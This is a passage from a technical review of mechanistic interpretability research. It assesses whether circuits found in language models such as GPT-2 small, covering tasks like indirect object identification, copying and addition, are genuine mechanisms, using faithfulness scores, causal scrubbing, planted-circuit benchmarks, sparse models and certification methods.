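The researchers also found that some of the added heads pass information about the object to the S-Inhibition heads, which then steer the Name Movers towards the wrong, repeated name. Copying only this changed signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 mistakes. When the researchers replaced the object's contribution with that of "snack", so that "gave a bone to" was processed partly as "gave a snack to", the circuit again produced the correct name on 107 prompts. This fits uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that the object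 activates something outside the published circuit, although the two studies concern different failures.

These results give the published circuit more support than its score of 15.2 per cent does. The heads that Wang and colleagues identified also take part in the mistakes, where they respond to inputs that the circuit leaves out. The account is therefore incomplete, but its description of the Name Movers and S-Inhibition heads helped the researchers explain behaviour that it had not covered.

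### How far a high score can be trusted

A good circuit should also reproduce the model's mistakes, but doing so doesn't guarantee that it captures the mechanism or is specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests specificity on six tasks in five models by ablating each task's circuit and measuring the damage to every task. For circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks and found with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's. With another search method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits shared many MLP blocks. Circuits made of single neurons were far more specific, but the neurons varied greatly from one example to the next. The test treats a circuit as a set of parts, so it can't rule out that two tasks use the same blocks in different ways.

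A high faithfulness score is good evidence that a circuit contains much of what lets the model succeed on typical prompts, especially if random circuits many times its size do worse. A small difference in score is a poor reason to prefer one circuit over another, unless the same circuit also scores higher under other reasonable ablations. The score also does little to explain why a model went wrong, because a circuit can score highly by getting right the prompts that the model got wrong.

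## Whether a task has one circuit, and whether it holds on other prompts

Sometimes two circuits score equally well on faithfulness, so their scores give no reason to call either one the mechanism. Nobody knows how often this happens in a language model, because each edge can be in or out of a circuit, which makes far too many possible circuits to check. But researchers can check every possible circuit in a network with a few neurons.

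### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They had trained it to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs of 0 or 1 and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Several combinations of simpler logical steps produce XOR. One is to check whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), then answer 1 if OR holds and AND doesn't. Another is to check for "the first input but not the second" and "the second but not the first", then answer 1 if either holds.

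The researchers first searched for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. For each one, they looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that together compute XOR. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

An invented neuron shows where so many interpretations can come from. Suppose it simply adds the two inputs.

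| Inputs | Activation | Counting above 0.5 as "1" | Counting above 1.5 as "1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes OR with the lower cut-off and AND with the higher one. Its activations give no reason to prefer either cut-off. Several neurons like this allow many more possible interpretations, but an interpretation counts only if each gate's output follows from the outputs of the gates that feed it.

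Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. They tested candidates with the kind of interchange intervention that Geiger and colleagues used, and found 159 matches that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm. So one of the most demanding tests in the field could not show which algorithm the network was running.

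As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. The same may happen in language models, which use the same components for many tasks. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 follow-up on similar networks, confirms that wider layers give more equivalent circuits. It also found only a weak link between training methods that encourage sparse networks and having a unique circuit.

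These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. In the invented example, the neuron holds a sum, so "it adds the inputs" is a better description than OR or AND, which are each only partly right. The search missed that description because it allowed only yes-or-no variables. XOR also has just four combinations of inputs, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation.

Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ from their toy networks, but say that someone would have to show why the problem goes away in language models. They also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone of a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s.

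### Separate circuits in a language model

Researchers can't list all the circuits in GPT-2, but they can search for a second one that differs from the first. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for indirect object identification (IOI). They ran a program that learns which edges to keep, then ran it again with a penalty for choosing the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, while random sets of those sizes would share about 46. With all edges outside it set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt.

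The researchers found 20 such circuits, and the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking as they found more. They also found a circuit with just three edges, but the program could still find a good circuit when they ruled out any one of them. They conclude that circuits are meaningful, but that each is one of many valid ways to perform the task and should not be called *the* mechanism.

They distinguish these alternatives from backup heads, which take over when a researcher ablates part of the model, because they think the alternatives coexist while the model is running normally. The evidence for this is weaker, since the program switches edges on and off until the remaining ones can do the task, and so may find routes that the intact model never relies on. Three edges can hardly carry out the whole sequence of detecting, suppressing and copying names that Wang and colleagues traced,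 so they seem more likely to be a shortcut that works only when everything else is removed.

Another of their results counts against two independent mechanisms. When they removed the first circuit's edges, the model's accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between two names. But the remaining edges included 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289, so the model should have done better if the second circuit worked independently. The 96 edges the circuits share may be vital, or other edges may interfere with the second circuit. Either way, a circuit's ability to do the task in isolation doesn't show that it does the task in the full model.

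Yavuz studied a similar question about small groups of neurons. For example, three small models correctly answered "Scar" when asked "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz chose 12 neurons in each model and patched in their values from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The models then preferred "Simba". Across all questions of this type, patching 12 chosen neurons switched the answer in this way in 28 of 32 cases, and patching 12 random neurons never did.

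Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons and found that a few neurons were usually enough to switch the answer. Among questions where the full group worked, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer on 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Yavuz judged these subsets by the scores of the two answers and did not check what the models would then write.

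Two separate subsets need not be two mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the right answer's lead by 0.7. If the lead is 2, any three neurons can overturn it, and the 12 can be divided into four separate sets of three. If the lead is 6, it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must share at least six. The neurons work the same way in both cases, but the model is more confident in the second.

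The real neurons behaved roughly like this. A scaled sum of their individual effects accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of the variation between subsets, depending on the model. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the lead was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact split means little, but simple addition would predict that separate subsets are less common when the lead is larger.

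### Circuits for common and rare words

Makou and colleagues looked at whether circuits that look different also work differently. Their main task was pure copying, with prompts that contained five random words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again. The model had to supply the sixth. They sorted words into four groups by how often each occurs in the models' training text, and added a mixed sample as a control. They ran ACDC three times on each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

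Circuits from the same frequency group overlapped slightly more than circuits from different groups, by 0.013 to 0.032 on a scale where 1 means identical. The difference was too consistent to be chance. In the larger models, many edges appeared in the circuits for only one group. Someone who compared only the lists of edges might well conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

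To test this, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found for only one group. If the added edges were specialised, they should have helped mostly with that group's words. In Pythia-1.4B they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own group and by 0.733 on the others, so 97 per cent of the benefit carried over. In the other models, 81 to 96 per cent carried over. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.03.

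The edges common to all five conditions alone recovered 71 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 per cent in the largest, whereas edges that appeared in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it. One would expect this if the model has several interchangeable routes for the same information and ACDC keeps a different selection each time. Keeping only the edges found in every search would then discard most of what the circuit needs.

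A test that finds no difference between circuits is convincing only if it can detect one that exists, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one opening symbol, the model had to copy from the prompt. After another, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall from the table on MLP blocks. When the researchers applied their usual method to these models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and adding one rule's edges gave no benefit on the other rule.

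The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a circuit's components, including edges the search rejected. For the edges common to all five conditions, this raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, compared with keeping only the selected edges. A badly incomplete circuit can therefore look nearly complete. Miller and colleagues had found the opposite for the IOI circuit, which scored higher with only its own edges, so the edges a circuit leaves out may help in one task and hurt in another.

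The evidence for a shared computation is good, but it comes from very simple behaviour. A second task, making verbs agree with their subjects, gave similar results for transfer. The researchers also swapped internal states between prompts with rare and common words, and every model except the smallest gave the answer that matched the swapped-in state at least 94 per cent of the time. But these figures come from layers near the output, where the answer is probably almost fixed, so they don't show much about how the model computed it.

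### Changing the analysis

*Explanation Multiplicity* uses one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, IOI, and varies the settings of the analysis. It examines what would happen if companies used circuits to meet the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. The same program converts each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves.

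The study tested 15,840 combinations of settings from published methods, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The resulting statements differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs, and the median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of its edges. The most common statement, at 41 per cent, was that the behaviour is spread over many components in the early layers. The next, at 28 per cent, was that it is in a few components in the late layers. Two companies could therefore file contradictory documents about the same model, each backed by a defensible analysis. Requiring everyone to use the same evaluation metric would reduce disagreement more than fixing any other single choice, but 59 per cent of pairs would still differ.

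Differences in size account for much of this. About a third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000. If a 10,000-edge circuit contains every edge of a 10-edge circuit, their overlap is only 0.1 per cent. When the study compared circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, the statements differed in 27 per cent of pairs, against 38 per cent for random circuits. The 27 per cent figure is a fairer estimate of how often two analysts would disagree about where the behaviour arises, but it is still too high for an official document.

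The study also replies directly to Makou and colleagues. If different circuits were interchangeable, they should be right and wrong on the same prompts. On average, two circuits agreed in this sense on 60.3 per cent of prompts. Some agreement happens by luck, and the study corrects for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

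Chance agreement here was about 59.7 per cent, which is why kappa came to only 0.015.

This is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it first appears. At some circuit sizes, average accuracy was as low as 51 per cent, about chance when choosing between two names. Such circuits don't perform the task, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. Where accuracy was highest, circuits were right about 95 per cent of the time, and their few mistakes could be close calls that a small disturbance might reverse.

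Makou and colleagues' circuits might not pass this test either. Excluding those from the smallest model, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts. But the circuits were right on roughly 88 to 96 per cent of prompts, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 79 to 92 per cent. Agreement about which prompts the circuits get right therefore can't settle the dispute. The better evidence that circuits are interchangeable is that edges found on one group of words helped about as much with the others, and *Explanation Multiplicity* has no comparable test.

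### Several mechanisms in one circuit

The opposite problem is that a single circuit can combine several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates this by deliberately mixing addition with entity binding, a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in a given box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the tasks seem to use different mechanisms.

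The researchers then searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of the two tasks. This circuit scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, better than the 0.60 of that task's own circuit. About 28 per cent of its edges were in both of the original circuits, 15 per cent were only in the addition circuit and 55 per cent were only in the entity-binding circuit. The search had in effect merged two circuits, which could not be detected from the scores.

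Ordinary tasks might hide the same kind of mixture, as the work on arithmetic rules suggests. To look for it, the researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the kind of words while keeping the task the same. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. A circuit failed to transfer if it was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. These are the results for 136 pairs in three models:

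| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the pairs. Every circuit for sequence completion, which is much like Makou and colleagues' copying task, worked on the other variants, but for IOI only 3 of 21 pairs transferred in both directions.

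A pair in which neither circuit transfers is the best evidence of two mechanisms, and there were only seven such pairs. One-way transfer is harder to interpret. Adding three numbers may require everything that adding two does, plus something more, in which case the circuit for three numbers will work for two but not the reverse. One-way transfer could also mean that two different mechanisms share some parts. Some of the failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts that asked for the eighth.

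Overlap poorly predicted which circuits would transfer. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit transferred.

The researchers suggest grouping prompts before looking for circuits, according to which edges seem to matter for each prompt. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, this largely separated the two variants without using labels. In the other pairs, it did not consistently reveal more structure than grouping the prompts at random.

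### The indirect-object circuit on altered prompts

Wang and colleagues had already shown that GPT-2 small makes more mistakes when a prompt repeats both names, but they tested only the full model on such prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also tested the circuit, in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In their prompts, John still gives Mary a drink, but one or two extra sentences mention Mary again, so her name appears two or three times. A circuit that simply rules out repeated names should fail on these prompts. The table gives the average logit differences.

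| Prompt | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model's prediction became less certain as Mary's name recurred, but the circuit's did not. In the published circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive information only from the second "John", because no other name occurs twice in the original prompts. To isolate the circuit, the researchers had to replace everything arriving from other positions with an average, so the circuit doesn't detect that "Mary" is also repeated, and it suppresses "John" every time. In the full model, some of the same heads divide their attention between the two repeated names.

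The researchers then repeated Wang and colleagues' search on the new prompts and found that the same heads mattered and no others. They had to add only 10 edges to the original 110 to account for the second "Mary". These edges gave the repetition heads access to that word. They added another 10 for the third "Mary". The circuit's logit difference was then 77 to 79 per cent of the model's, and the circuit, like the model, became less certain on the altered prompts.

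This result is encouraging for the original account. The published circuit was incorrect for the new prompts, but the heads had the same functions, and knowing those functions made the correction fairly easy to find. A list of edges without an explanation would have helped much less. The explanation is still partial, since the researchers don't fully know how the model determines which repeated name to suppress. They found one early head that attends mainly to whichever name comes first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary".

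Other changes to the prompt seem to matter more. According to Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt in GPT-2 small and two other models. The circuits fell into families based on features of the sentence template, such as the order of the names. A Name Mover head could keep its general role across templates while receiving quite different internal signals. So heads that appear in two circuits may not do exactly the same computation in both.

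### Why the studies disagree

Many of these results are compatible because the studies varied different things. Makou and colleagues changed how common the words were, which doesn't affect how to copy them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* changed features that could reasonably require a different procedure, such as the number of people in a sentence. A model can copy rare and common words in the same way and still process a passive sentence differently from an active one. *Explanation Multiplicity* mostly varied the analysis, so its results show how much the method affects the circuit found, but can't show how many mechanisms the model has.

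The studies also set different standards for transfer. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words were right on 92 per cent of prompts with common words, but circuits found on common words were right on only 72 per cent of prompts with rarer words. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* would probably count this as one-way transfer. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. Size explains the one-way results in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* less well, since all of its circuits kept the same share of the model's edges.

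The search method can affect a circuit more than the task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared two methods that estimate importance from a model's gradients or a related signal. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. We can therefore learn very little about the model from a difference between two published circuits if the researchers used different methods.

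How stable a circuit looks depends just as much on the choice of unit. With one of the methods in the same study, attention heads and MLP blocks that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 89 per cent of each example's circuit. For individual neurons, in the same models and on the same tasks, the figure was 4 per cent.

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) show how the method of comparison can make circuits look alike. They trained transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs, then compared circuits from an ordinary model and one trained so that most of its weights were zero. The circuits looked very similar when judged by their ten most important attention heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the program always broke ties in the same way, so it tended to pick the same heads from both models.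 When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. It was also low when they compared groups of connections.

### Whether several circuits are a problem

A defender can reply that it doesn't matter how many circuits there are if they all carry out the same computation. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control what the network does. They compare this with classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

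The reply works well for copying, because researchers know that the shared computation runs from previous-token heads to induction heads. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of induction were in the part of the circuit shared by all conditions. The edges that varied between conditions came mostly from heads with no clear role in copying.

Removing one circuit can disable a behaviour even when the model has several circuits for it. When Makou and colleagues removed any one of their 75 circuits for copying and left everything else in place, the model almost never copied correctly. The circuits must therefore share something essential, even though their lists of edges vary.

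The reply is less convincing where nobody has identified the shared computation. Matching answers don't establish that there is one, as the Clock and Pizza networks showed. In the XOR network, two different algorithms passed every swap. An automated search returns edges but not their functions, so a researcher can't tell from two lists of edges whether they describe the same computation.

How much the varying edges matter also depends on what people want the circuit for. People can ignore those edges if they want to know how a model copies, but not if they have to state which layers are responsible for a decision, because defensible analyses of the same model gave contradictory answers.

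The reply also doesn't help when a circuit combines several computations. The merged circuit for addition and entity binding was faithful to both tasks, but anyone who treated it as a single mechanism would have misunderstood both. The same may be true of IOI, where circuits for different versions of the task often failed on each other's prompts.

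## Tests that could tell a mechanism from a correlate

Researchers can learn more by proposing a computation and predicting what should happen if they are right than by only listing a circuit's edges. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation each component performs, then predicting where its effect should appear, which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

### Causal scrubbing

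Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns this idea into a procedure. Researchers write their hypothesis as a small graph of steps and match each step to a part of the network. The hypothesis then implies that many activations can be swapped between inputs without affecting performance. A program makes all of those swaps at once, choosing the inputs at random, and measures how well the network still performs.

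Suppose a network receives three numbers and should answer "yes" if at least one of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and a final step answers "yes" if either check succeeds. Another part, C, supposedly doesn't matter. The program could test this on the input (5, 6, 7) as follows:

1. Replace A's output with its output on (8, 0, 4). This should make no difference, because 8 is also greater than 3.
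2. Replace B's output with its output on (1, 9, 2), because 9, like 6, is greater than 3.
3. Replace C's output with its output on any input at all, such as (0, 2, 1).
4. Run the final step on these replacements. The answer should still be "yes".

If the network relies on C, or if A also responds to the third number, these swaps will make the network perform worse. A faithfulness test removes only what lies outside the circuit, whereas scrubbing also removes any information inside the circuit that the hypothesis doesn't mention.

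Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The most detailed hypothesis, about three attention heads and where they get their information, recovered 72 per cent of the performance. On this scale, 100 per cent is the intact network's loss and 0 is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled. Even so, the scrubbed network did worse than a model that gave every string a 26 per cent chance of being balanced, which was the proportion of balanced strings in the data. The scrubbed network's loss was 1.22, against 0.57 for the simpler model, partly because it still assigns very high probabilities to its wrong answers.

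A simple version of the usual account of induction heads in a two-layer model recovered only 35 per cent of the performance on web text. Redwood Research raised this to 86 per cent with several changes to the account, such as letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

Variengien, one of Wang's co-authors, later scrubbed the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). With the MLP blocks free to carry any information, GPT-2 small kept 50 per cent of its logit difference, compared with 87 per cent faithfulness in the original study. When the circuit's heads could influence one another only directly, it kept 22 per cent. Results varied widely from prompt to prompt, but with 100 prompts, chance can't explain a gap this large. Variengien attributes the gap to resampling, which does more damage here than averaging, and to scrubbing's use of tests on individual paths.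 Variengien concluded that the published explanation was weaker than it had appeared from its faithfulness score, but did not think the result seriously undermined the paper's claims.

It is hard to say how bad a score of 50 per cent is. One of the Redwood researchers later admitted not knowing what such numbers mean. Buck Shlegeris, who also helped develop the method, has since argued that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a realistic model, and that researchers should judge their techniques by whether they help with some practical task. A low score still shows that the hypothesis leaves out something important, though it doesn't identify what is missing.

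A high score doesn't prove that an explanation is correct either. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a program that adds up a list of numbers but always makes the total 2 too high. The last number is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Someone wrongly supposes that the program ignores this number, so scrubbing replaces it at random.

| Last number | Replacement | Error after scrubbing |
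|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

The average error is 2, the same as before, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. Checking inputs one by one would expose the problem, as would comparing the scrubbed output with the program's own output, since they differ half the time. In the discussion of the post, a defender of the original score objects that such a comparison would penalise a hypothesis for leaving out random interference that has no effect on average performance. The objection is reasonable if researchers want to know why a model does well on average, but it doesn't help them explain particular mistakes.

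Scrubbing also can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the prompts. In the standard IOI sentences, the person whose name occurs twice is always the one handing something over. A head that detects the giver could therefore be mistaken for a head that detects repetition. To tell them apart, researchers need sentences in which the repeated name isn't the giver's.

### Networks with a known circuit

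Researchers can check their methods on networks whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, converts a short program into transformer weights without training. Miller and colleagues found that search programs can recover a circuit in such a network perfectly if they use the right form of ablation. However, the weights look very different from those that training produces.

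InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, is more realistic. Each network was trained to follow a chosen algorithm, with the algorithm's steps assigned to particular components. Training imposed three conditions: the network had to solve the task, swapping an assigned component's activations had to change the answer as the algorithm predicts, and swapping any other component's activations had to leave the answer unchanged.

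Geng and colleagues used ten of these networks to test faithfulness scores, comparing each planted circuit with altered versions of the same size. With resampling, the score misranked the planted circuit against an altered one in 0 to 9.3 per cent of pairs, depending on the network. These errors reduced agreement with the network by at most about a third of a percentage point on average. With zero ablation, the score misranked 72 per cent of pairs in one network, and the circuit with the better score agreed with the network 61 percentage points less often on average.

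This gives resampling some support, although Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit was better. It is less clear how far success on networks with planted circuits carries over to ordinary models. InterpBench's training discourages backup components, because a backup would stop a swap from changing the answer as the algorithm predicts. GPT-2 small has backups, so a method could find every planted circuit and still miss part of the IOI mechanism. Failure on a planted circuit is much clearer evidence against a method than success is in its favour.

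### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combines tests on a planted circuit with tests on ordinary models. Its circuit track covers indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic with one- and two-digit numbers, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It uses four trained models, including Llama-3.1 8B, the largest, and GPT-2 small, which can do only the IOI task.

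The benchmark compares search methods, not individual circuits. Each method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's edges to all of them. Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against size and calculate two scores:

performance score = area under the faithfulness curve

distance score = area between the curve and 1

Suppose faithfulness is 0.8 over half the range of circuit sizes and 1.2 over the other half. The performance score is the average, 1.0, which looks like a perfect match to the model. The distance score, which is ideally 0, is 0.2 because it counts departures from 1 in both directions.

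A weakness of both formulas is that they measure circuit size as a share of all edges. Circuits that keep more than a tenth of the edges therefore take up nine tenths of the scale, and the small circuits that people might understand hardly affect the result.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a planted IOI circuit to check whether a method ranks the planted edges above the others. Nobody knows the right circuits in ordinary models, so for those models their benchmark relies on faithfulness and has the same problems as any other faithfulness score.

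In the first results, the best methods either estimated each part's importance or learned which edges to keep. The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task then made the benchmark an open competition. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits and improved on the earlier results by combining methods and adding constraints to the search. The benchmark keeps one test set private, with IOI names and objects absent from the public data, which makes it harder to score well by fitting familiar prompts. The gains on ordinary models show that searches are getting better at finding faithful circuits, but only the planted circuit can show whether they are also getting better at finding mechanisms.

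### Models trained to have small circuits

Another option is to train a model that is easier to understand. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described transformers trained on Python code with nearly all of their weights held at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Their circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

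One circuit closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. Two neurons in an early layer detect quotation marks and distinguish single from double. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the current position, where the model outputs the matching mark. In tests, the circuit could do the task alone, and the model failed without it. The circuit has so few connections that the researchers could inspect each one, which is impossible for a circuit with thousands.

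These models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights.

A clear circuit in a sparse model is evidence that a transformer can solve the task that way, but an ordinary model might solve it differently. The OpenAI researchers tried to connect the two by training translations between the activations of an ordinary model and those of a sparse one, with promising but preliminary results.

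### How much freedom a mapping should have

An interchange intervention is weaker evidence when researchers have more freedom in how they match the algorithm to the network. Sutter and colleagues used a flexible recoding of activations to match an IOI algorithm even to random networks. They also prove that, without limits on the recoding, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every input produces a different pattern of activations and that every possible output can be produced by some pattern.

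The match is possible because the recoding can compute the answers itself. If every prompt has its own pattern, the recoding can use that pattern to identify the prompt, as in a lookup table. It can then compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap, and supply a pattern that makes the network give that answer. This procedure doesn't depend on how the network normally finds its answers.

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem for decades. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that simple theories of what it means to run a computation are trivial, because almost any physical system would satisfy them. One response was to require each part of the computation to correspond to its own part of the system.

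The most common restriction for neural networks is to allow only linear recodings, such as rotations. This restores much of the test's power, as the IOI experiment showed. But linear recodings sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even a linear recoding can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues also know of no principled reason to require linearity, since networks seem to store some information in non-linear ways.

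A second safeguard is to test the recoding on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their flexible recoding no longer worked well. This check requires no assumption about how the network stores information.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear recodings can mislead too. In an English language model, one direction in the activations may distinguish "man" from "woman", while another controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear recoding can link the two directions, so that swapping the gender changes the verb. This makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, when it doesn't. Unlike the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues found, the direction that changes the verb can be one the model normally uses. The researchers found false links of this kind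 in trained models, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

As a control before trusting a trained recoding, researchers can use the same method to look for a relationship that the model shouldn't have, such as gender controlling the verb. If the method finds that relationship too, its success with the intended algorithm provides very little evidence that the model uses that algorithm.

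### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* addresses the concern that slightly different prompts would have produced a different circuit. Its procedure randomly deletes some of the prompts, runs an ordinary circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. At a 95 per cent threshold, it certifies a component as part of the circuit if more than 95 per cent of such searches would include it, and as outside the circuit if more than 95 per cent would leave it out. It leaves other components undecided and omits them from the final circuit.

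With 99.9 per cent confidence, adding, removing or replacing up to r prompts can't reverse a certified decision. The value of r is

r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln(p), rounded down

where τ is the threshold and p is the probability of deleting each prompt. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers just one change. The largest value the researchers report is 59. To reach it, each search has to delete about 99 per cent of the prompts, which would leave about 100 out of 10,000.

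On ordinary IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit needed 12.9 per cent of the edges to get every answer right, while the standard circuit needed 30 per cent. On a harder version of the task, with prompts unlike those used in the search, the full model answered 79 per cent of prompts correctly, the standard circuit 85 per cent and the certified circuit 91 per cent. The paper presents the higher accuracy as an improvement, but a circuit that corrects the model's mistakes isn't necessarily a better explanation of the model.

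The guarantee covers only changes to the prompts. A different metric or form of ablation could still produce a different circuit, and if the search always makes the same mistake, that mistake can be certified. Undecided components could also enter the circuit after the prompts change. A few edits are also a small change compared with a new sentence structure. According to *Certified Circuits*, Hadad and colleagues (2026) instead guarantee that a fixed circuit will remain faithful when the input itself changes slightly, but their method works only for small models.

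### What each view predicts

The four views of circuits lead to different expectations about these tests. The table also includes agreement on the model's mistakes.

| Test | Circuits are real mechanisms | Circuits reflect prompts and method | The mechanism is many shallow rules | Complex behaviour can't be read from circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing a short algorithm | Performance survives, prompt by prompt | Performance survives only with the original prompts and settings | The algorithm fails, but a longer list of narrow rules passes | Scores fall as behaviour becomes more complex |
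| Searching for a planted circuit | Good methods find it, even in realistic networks | Success depends on the ablation and metric | No distinctive prediction | Success declines as the planted mechanism grows |
| Training with sparse weights | Small circuits also help explain ordinary models | Different methods still find different circuits | Circuits consist of separate narrow rules | Circuits for complex behaviour stay large |
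| Swapping variables on new prompts | Answers change as predicted, and controls fail | Predictions fail, or controls do equally well | Predictions hold for some kinds of prompt only | Predictions hold for simple tasks only |
| Certifying against prompt changes | Most of the circuit passes | Few parts pass, or other settings certify different parts | Different kinds of prompt certify different parts | Many parts remain undecided |
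| Comparing mistakes | The circuit makes the model's mistakes | The circuit often gives another answer | Mistakes occur where the rules conflict or don't apply | Many mistakes come from outside any small circuit |

Some results fit more than one explanation. For example, a circuit may fail on new prompts because it reflects the old ones, or because the model uses different rules for different sentences. Researchers can separate these explanations by searching again on each kind of prompt with several methods. The methods should agree on a circuit for each kind of sentence if the model uses different rules, but continue to disagree if the circuits mostly reflect the method used to find them.

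### Testing the claim that a circuit performs IOI

The claim "this circuit performs IOI" is too vague to test. A more precise claim is that the S-Inhibition heads send the Name Movers information about which of the two positions holds the repeated name, causing the Name Movers to attend to the other name and copy it. Researchers can derive a prediction from this claim before running any new experiments.

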